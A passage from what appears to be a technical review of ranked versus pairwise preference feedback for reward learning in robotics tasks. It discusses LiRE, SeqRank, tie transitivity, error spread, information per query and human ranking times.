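Each answer roughly halves the part of the list that remains, so a list needs far fewer answers than it has pairs. For eight segments, the second needs one answer, the third and fourth at most two each, and the other four at most three each. This adds up to 17 answers for 28 pairs. The advantage grows with the length of the list:

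| Segments in the list | Pairs | Most answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 |
| 32 | 496 | 129 |

The drawback is that the teacher sees fewer different segments. Seventeen independent queries would show 34 segments instead of eight. Each insertion also takes more answers as the list gets longer. LiRE therefore limits the number of answers per list, usually to 100, and then starts a new list. A budget of 500 answers gives five lists, and the system never compares segments from different lists.

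Ties let the lists be built with fewer answers because a tie ends the search for a segment's place early. In LiRE's experiments, 100 answers placed about 47 segments in about nine groups. If the teacher never reported a tie, 100 answers would be guaranteed to place only 26 segments.

The system can't choose the next query until it has the answer to the previous one, so several people can't work on the same list at once, though they could presumably each build a separate list.

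### LiRE's reward loss

LiRE breaks each list into all its pairs. Two segments from the same group get an even-split label, and two from different groups get an ordinary one. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, but Choi and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry formula with

P(A preferred) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

where R is the sum of the learned rewards in a segment. The reward for each step is always between 0 and 2, so the probability can't be negative. The probability now depends on the ratio of the totals instead of the difference, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes nothing, while adding a constant does.

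This formula spreads out the rewards at the top. Suppose the model predicts that each of three segments has a 75% chance of beating the next one down. Under Bradley–Terry, their rewards could be 0, 1.1 and 2.2, which are evenly spaced. Under LiRE's formula, they could be 1, 3 and 9, so the upper gap is three times the lower one. Both sets of rewards predict the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers which spacing is right.

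Choi and colleagues argue that a list shows how strong preferences are as well as their direction. If C is above B and B is above A, then C must beat A by more than it beats B. That is true, but the order alone doesn't show how large each gap is, as in the earlier example of a run, a walk and a fall. A longer list can help show this if many segments rank between the walk and the fall and few between the run and the walk, but that depends on which segments the system happened to draw.

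Choi and colleagues also tried a loss based on the Plackett–Luce model. They gave each group a target score, rising in equal steps from the bottom of the list to the top, and trained on each segment's chance of being named the best of ten. The equal steps are a guess about how much better each group is than the one below it. The pairwise loss worked better on most tasks.

### When ties are not transitive

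LiRE assumes that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This fails whenever a tie means that the teacher can't see a difference, as with the robots walking at 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 metres per second.

Suppose that a teacher reports a tie when two returns differ by less than 10, and that three segments have returns of 100, 94 and 88. The teacher calls 100 and 94 equal, and also 94 and 88, but prefers 100 to 88. No list of groups can fit all three answers. The list that LiRE builds depends on the order in which the segments arrive. If it always compares a new segment with the first member of a group, the results are:

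| Order of arrival | Resulting list, worst to best | Pair on which the teacher would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 94, 88 | {88}, {100, 94} | 94 against 88: the teacher sees a tie |
| 100, 88, 94 | {88, 94}, {100} | 100 against 94: the teacher sees a tie |
| 94, 100, 88 | {94, 100, 88} | 100 against 88: the teacher prefers 100 |

In the first two cases, the list happens to be right about a pair that the teacher could not order. The third case is worse because the system records an even split for a pair that the teacher could have ordered.

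If the system compares every new segment with the same member of a group, all members are within 10 points of that member, so the group spans less than 20 points. If it picks a different member each time, the group's range can keep growing. For example, 82 ties with 88, then 76 ties with 82, and so on.

LiRE's simulated teacher violates the assumption of transitivity because it reports a tie whenever two segments differ by less than 12.5 points out of a possible 250. Transitivity can also fail when criteria conflict. For example, a teacher may report that a slow, upright walk ties with both a fast, hunched walk and a slightly faster hunched one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity may not hold in practice, and suggest that future work could build a separate list for each criterion.

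### How one wrong answer spreads

A wrong answer to an ordinary query produces one wrong label, but in a list the system also infers other pairs from that answer. Suppose a list contains seven segments with returns of 10, 20, 30, ..., 70. The teacher first compares a new segment with the middle one, 40, and wrongly says the new one is worse. The search moves to the lower half, where the teacher correctly says the new segment is better than 20 and 30. The new segment ends up between 30 and 40, however high its true return is.

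| True return of the new segment | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 41 | 1 of 7 (with 40) |
| 55 | 2 of 7 (with 40 and 50) |
| 75 | 4 of 7 (with 40, 50, 60 and 70) |

An error on the close pair, 41 and 40, reverses only that pair, because no other segment lies between them. In a more crowded list, several segments might lie between the two, and the new segment would be in the wrong order with all of them. Each of those pairs would be even closer than the one the teacher misjudged, so if the rest of the list is correct, a single error on a close pair can reverse only close pairs. Each reversal should do little harm, as Li and colleagues argue for close pairs in general, but a crowded list may have more of them.

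Wrong guesses on close pairs can combine into a larger error. Suppose a teacher notices only differences of 3 points or more and otherwise has to guess. SeqRank's sequential version shows segments with returns of 52, 50 and 48 in that order, so the teacher guesses on 52 against 50 and again on 50 against 48. The system correctly infers that 52 beats 48 if both guesses are right, which happens a quarter of the time, and infers the reverse if both are wrong, which is equally likely. The inferred label is therefore right only half the time, even though the teacher could have ordered that pair correctly every time.

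The option to report a tie prevents this reversal. With the same three segments, LiRE would put 50 in a group with 52. If the teacher then compared 48 with 52, LiRE would correctly place 48 below the group. If the teacher compared 48 with 50 instead, all three would end up in one group, and the system would record an even split for 52 and 48. That label is also wrong, but it pulls the two rewards together rather than reversing their order.

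Choi and colleagues tested LiRE with up to 30% of the answers changed at random, and it lost less performance than training on independent pairs did. This was probably a harder test than errors on close pairs alone, because random errors also fall on distant pairs, where each one can misplace a segment by half the list. They did not test what happens when a teacher repeatedly guesses on neighbouring segments, which is how small errors build up into large ones.

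## Whether rankings teach more than pairwise queries

A ranking of five segments implies ten pairwise preferences but is not ten times as useful as one pairwise answer. Papers measure the benefit per query, per implied pair or per minute of the teacher's time, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

A simple case shows the difference. Suppose that a teacher who follows the Plackett–Luce model ranks several equally good segments. One choice among m such segments carries 1 − 1/m units of statistical information, a measure of how precisely many such answers would determine the reward gaps. A pairwise answer therefore carries 1/2. A ranking of three consists of a choice among three and a choice between two, which carry 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, or 2.3 times as much. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

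| Segments | Implied pairs | Value of a full ranking, in pairwise answers | Value of naming only the best | Information left after rank breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 94% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 88% |

One ranking of five behaviours is worth more than five pairwise answers. It implies ten pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent, so each is worth only about half an answer. The ranking's value per minute depends on how long people take to rank.

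### Theorems on longer rankings

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a theorem related to the last column of the table. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, then with enough data, fitting the full ranking formula estimates the reward more precisely than rank breaking does. The advantage can be small. In the simple case above, rank breaking would need about 109 rankings of five segments to match 100 rankings fitted with the full formula.

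*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites a 2025 result by Lee, Yi and Oh, who prove that the learner can need fewer queries as rankings get longer, which earlier analyses of rankings had not shown. Their proof assumes the Plackett–Luce model and requires the learner to choose informative sets of options. In their experiments, rank breaking performed better than the full formula and needed less computation. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the length of the rankings rather than how to train on them.

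Two earlier papers show that the teacher has to order several items for a longer list to help much. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) considers a learner that must rank n items to within an error of ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ. If the teacher names only the best item in each set, the number of queries needed grows as

(n/ε²) × ln(n/δ)

and this is the same for large sets as for pairs. If the teacher ranks the top m items, the learner needs about m times fewer queries. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, find the same m-fold reduction for the easier problem of finding one nearly best item. The table has the same pattern. Naming the best segment is never worth more than two pairwise answers, however large the set, while the value of a full ranking keeps growing.

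These results count queries, not the time it takes to answer them. They also assume that the teacher follows the Plackett–Luce formula at every step, even for the fifth choice from a long list. A person who is tired or can't see a small difference will choose less accurately than the formula predicts.

### SeqRank's gains over independent pairs

SeqRank and LiRE partly avoid the question of time, because the teacher compares only two clips at once. An answer should take about as long as in an ordinary query, or less if the teacher remembers one of the clips.

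Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank with ten runs per task and the same number of answers for each method. The table averages their final results over tasks.

| | Independent pairs | Sequential comparison | Root comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs per answer, in theory | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Reward, five locomotion tasks | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Success, six manipulation tasks | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |

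Root comparison, which always shows the best segment so far, beat independent pairs on all 11 tasks. The average gain in reward was 29%, although nearly two thirds of it came from the walking Quadruped. Sequential comparison barely improved results on manipulation tasks despite its extra pairs, so the number of implied pairs poorly predicts how much the agent will learn.

The theory does not explain why root comparison does so much better. Hwang and colleagues prove that their bound on the reward model's error shrinks with more training rounds at the same rate for root comparison as for independent pairs, and slightly more slowly for sequential comparison. The proof assumes a teacher who can order every pair without error. The simulated teacher in the experiments also never made a mistake or reported a tie, so SeqRank's gains there can't come from avoiding close pairs.

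The trials with people are more relevant. Five participants trained a Cheetah from scratch with 200 answers. Root comparison led to 48% more reward than independent pairs, and sequential comparison to 39% more. SeqRank has no tie option, so these participants presumably misjudged some close pairs, but the inferred preferences still seem to have helped. Thirty others gave 20 answers each to fine-tune agents that had already trained with a simulated teacher. Average satisfaction, on a scale from one to five, was 2.2 for independent pairs, 3.0 for sequential comparison and 3.9 for root comparison.

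### How much of LiRE's gain comes from the lists

LiRE differs from ordinary pairwise training in two ways: it builds ranked lists, and it replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with one based on the ratio of rewards. Choi and colleagues tested each change separately. These are the success rates with 500 answers, averaged over eight Meta-World tasks:

| | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
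| Bradley–Terry formula | 40% | 46% |
| Ratio formula | 54% | 75% |

With the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the lists raised success by only about 5 points. With the ratio formula, they raised it by 21 points, but almost all of that gain came from four of the eight tasks. In another reported comparison, LiRE with 200 answers beat independent pairs with 1,000, but the pairs used the Bradley–Terry formula rather than the ratio formula, so the advantage is not due to the lists alone.

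The amount of training also affects the results. Each answer in LiRE produced about 11 pairs, so a reward model that passes over every pair also receives about 11 times as many updates. When Choi and colleagues increased the number of passes from 300 to 5,000 and kept the Bradley–Terry formula, success rose from 40% to 57% with independent pairs and from 46% to 75% with lists. Lists did better at both settings, but independent pairs with 5,000 passes also beat lists with 300. This suggests that comparisons at equal passes mix the value of extra information with that of extra training.

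Longer lists generally helped, even though they show the teacher fewer different segments. With a total of 500 answers and the ratio formula, the success rate on the button-pressing task rose from 37% with independent pairs to 54% with lists built from ten answers each, 67% with lists built from 100 answers each and 78% with a single list. On the lever-pulling task, lists built from ten answers each were no better than independent pairs, at 70%, but a single list reached 99%.

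LiRE also coped well with random errors. On the lever task, it did better with 30% of the teacher's answers corrupted than learning from independent pairs did with no errors. But doubling the simulated teacher's tie threshold from 12.5 to 25 points eliminated LiRE's advantage on the button task. A teacher who calls many pairs equal puts most segments into a few large groups, so the list contains little information about their order.

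In the only human trial, one of the authors gave 200 answers per method for the button task. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the success rate was 38% with independent pairs, 41% with SeqRank and 78% with LiRE. With the ratio formula, the rates were 43%, 74% and 91%. The differences are large, but an author who knows the task probably orders segments more consistently than an ordinary labeller would.

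### LiRE with a teacher who skips

Mu and colleagues tested LiRE under harder conditions in their benchmark for CLARIFY, a method that selects pairs the teacher can probably order. Their simulated teacher skipped a query if the two segments' rewards differed by less than half the average segment's reward, so LiRE could not learn from close pairs as ties. In LiRE's own experiments, the corresponding threshold was about 10%, and the teacher reported ties instead of skipping.

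The table shows five of the nine tasks. The figures are success rates for the first three and returns for the last two.

| Task | Independent pairs | Disagreement sampling | LiRE | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 14% | 57% | 46% | 78% |
| Pulling a handle | 80% | 84% | 52% | 95% |
| Hammering a nail | 0.1% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| Cheetah, running | 205 | 532 | 554 | 617 |
| Walker, walking | 323 | 646 | 789 | 796 |

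LiRE beat disagreement sampling on only three of the nine tasks, all of which are in the table. At a threshold of 70%, where the teacher skipped even more pairs, LiRE won on five of the nine, though some of the differences were tiny. CLARIFY beat LiRE on every task at the lower threshold.

The dial task suggests that LiRE depends on ties. LiRE succeeded 77% of the time with 1,000 answers in Choi's experiments, but 46% of the time here with the same number of answers and recordings of similar quality. Disagreement sampling did slightly better here, at 57% compared with 51%. The two studies used different segment lengths and thresholds, so the missing ties may not explain the whole drop. But a skip is a bigger problem for a ranked list than for independent pairs, because the system can place a new segment after a tie, while after a skip it can't even determine which half of the list to search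 next.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tests whether an AI teacher can make better use of longer rankings. The researchers trained reward models on a vision-language model's rankings of three to five images, using either the full Plackett–Luce formula or rank breaking. They compared this with two pairwise methods. One only asked the model which image was better, while the other, RL-VLM-F, had the model describe the images before choosing. Each round used four pairs or four rankings. The table gives average success over five runs.

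| Method | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Full formula, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Full formula, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rank breaking, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rank breaking, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rank breaking, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
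| RL-VLM-F, two calls per pair | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that at least one ranking length matched or beat the other methods in every environment is a generous reading of the table. The best length was four images for two tasks and five for the third, and someone starting a new task would not know which to choose. On the drawer task, all three lengths averaged lower with the full formula than either pairwise method. The best full-formula ranking result there, 86%, matched training on the true reward, as the abstract notes. But one poor run lowered the true-reward average, and both pairwise methods exceeded it.

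Averaged over all tasks and lengths, success was 52% with the full formula, 54% with rank breaking and 55% with simple pairs. A ranking of five implies ten times as many preferences as a pair, but rankings had no clear benefit even when each method had the same number of queries.

Nine statistical tests compared the full formula with rank breaking, one for each task and length. Only the difference on the button task with five images, 26% against 7%, was nominally significant (p = 0.045), and its p-value rose to 0.405 after correction for the number of tests. Five runs were too few to detect an advantage as small as the simple calculation predicts, because results varied widely between runs. With four images on the button task, for example, individual runs of the full formula ranged from 0% to 95%.

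A second experiment tested whether one ranking could replace several pairs. With a single ranking of three images per round, the full formula reached 49% on the drawer task after 182 calls to the model. The simple pairwise method reached 89% with 728 calls, and RL-VLM-F reached 92% with 1,456. The single ranking matched or beat RL-VLM-F in two of five runs but failed completely in one. The experiment did not include pairwise queries with only 182 calls, so it is unclear whether rankings or pairs work better when calls are limited.

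### How long people take to rank

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured how response time grows with the length of a list. Crowdworkers either ranked words from negative to positive or picked the most positive one. They also had to indicate which words were positive, or label the word they picked. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had data from 63 people for ranking and 83 for picking. A straight line fitted both sets of times well:

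seconds to rank = 4.41 × number of words − 0.32

seconds to pick one = 0.63 × number of words + 4.01

Dividing the values in this section's first table by these times gives a rough estimate of how much each format is worth per minute:

| Words | Seconds to rank | Pairwise answers' worth per minute | Seconds to pick the best | Pairwise answers' worth per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
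| 3 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |

Picking the better of two words is the closest equivalent to an ordinary comparison. By this estimate, a ranking of five is worth 5.4 times as much per query as picking from two, but only about 1.3 times as much per minute. A ranking of three is worth slightly less per minute than picking from two.

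The paper's learning experiments also give different results depending on whether answers or time are counted. The researchers trained a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, using simulated annotators based on earlier human ratings. To reach 75% accuracy, the classifier needed 468 answers when annotators picked one word from four, and 191 when they ranked all four. At the measured speeds, the picks would take about 51 minutes and the rankings about 55. Labelling single words would take 1,310 answers and 95 minutes. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculate that ranking ten words at a time would be the most efficient format they considered, but their simulated annotators don't get tired or less careful as the list grows.

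Ranking robot clips may be slower than ranking words. People can see several words at once, but they have to watch and remember each clip, and may need to replay some to settle a close pair. We know of no comparable timings for ranking clips, and no measurements of how fatigue affects consistency in long rankings of behaviour. Until someone collects this data, it is safer to assume that rankings reduce the number of queries than that they save time.

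### Close pairs inside a ranking

Close pairs are harder to avoid in rankings of randomly chosen segments than in independent pairwise queries, even though they make up the same share of pairs on average. Suppose that returns are spread evenly and the teacher can't order segments that differ by less than 5% of the range, as in LiRE's main experiments. About 10% of random pairs are then too close to order, but 67% of rankings of five segments contain at least one such pair, because each ranking covers ten pairs. If the system discarded every query with a close pair, it would therefore lose a much larger share of rankings than of pairwise queries. If it instead demanded a complete order, most rankings would include a guess.

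*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* required a complete ranking, whereas RL-VLM-F let the model decline to choose. This may be one reason the rankings had no clear advantage, although the researchers did not test rankings that allow ties.

Rankings can also help the learner order a close pair through comparisons with a third segment. Suppose the teacher notices only differences of 12.5 points or more, and so calls two segments with returns of 100 and 94 equal. If a third segment has a return of 110, the teacher will call it equal to the segment with 100 but better than the one with 94, which shows that the segment with 100 is the better of the two. In a list of 47 segments spread evenly from 0 to 250, about two of the other segments would reveal the order of this pair. With independent queries, each segment usually appears only once, so this evidence rarely arises.

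LiRE collects only some of the evidence that could separate two tied segments, because its search makes about two comparisons per segment and may never reach the one that would separate them. A system could look for this evidence deliberately by comparing tied segments with a neighbour slightly above or below them. It would have to keep individual ties in the data instead of assuming that all tied segments are equal.

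The choice of segments may matter more than the length of the list or the training formula. In a small follow-up on the drawer task, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* chose three images from different stages of the task instead of drawing them at random. With one ranking per round, average success over three runs rose from 27% to 93%, about the same as the pairwise methods had achieved with four to eight times as many calls. On the door task, the same approach reached only 25%, but five rankings per round raised success to 62%.

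Selecting segments by disagreement is less reliable. When Choi and colleagues chose segments for LiRE's lists this way, success improved on two tasks but fell on the button task. They suspect that the method sometimes picked too many similar segments, which are hard for the teacher to order.
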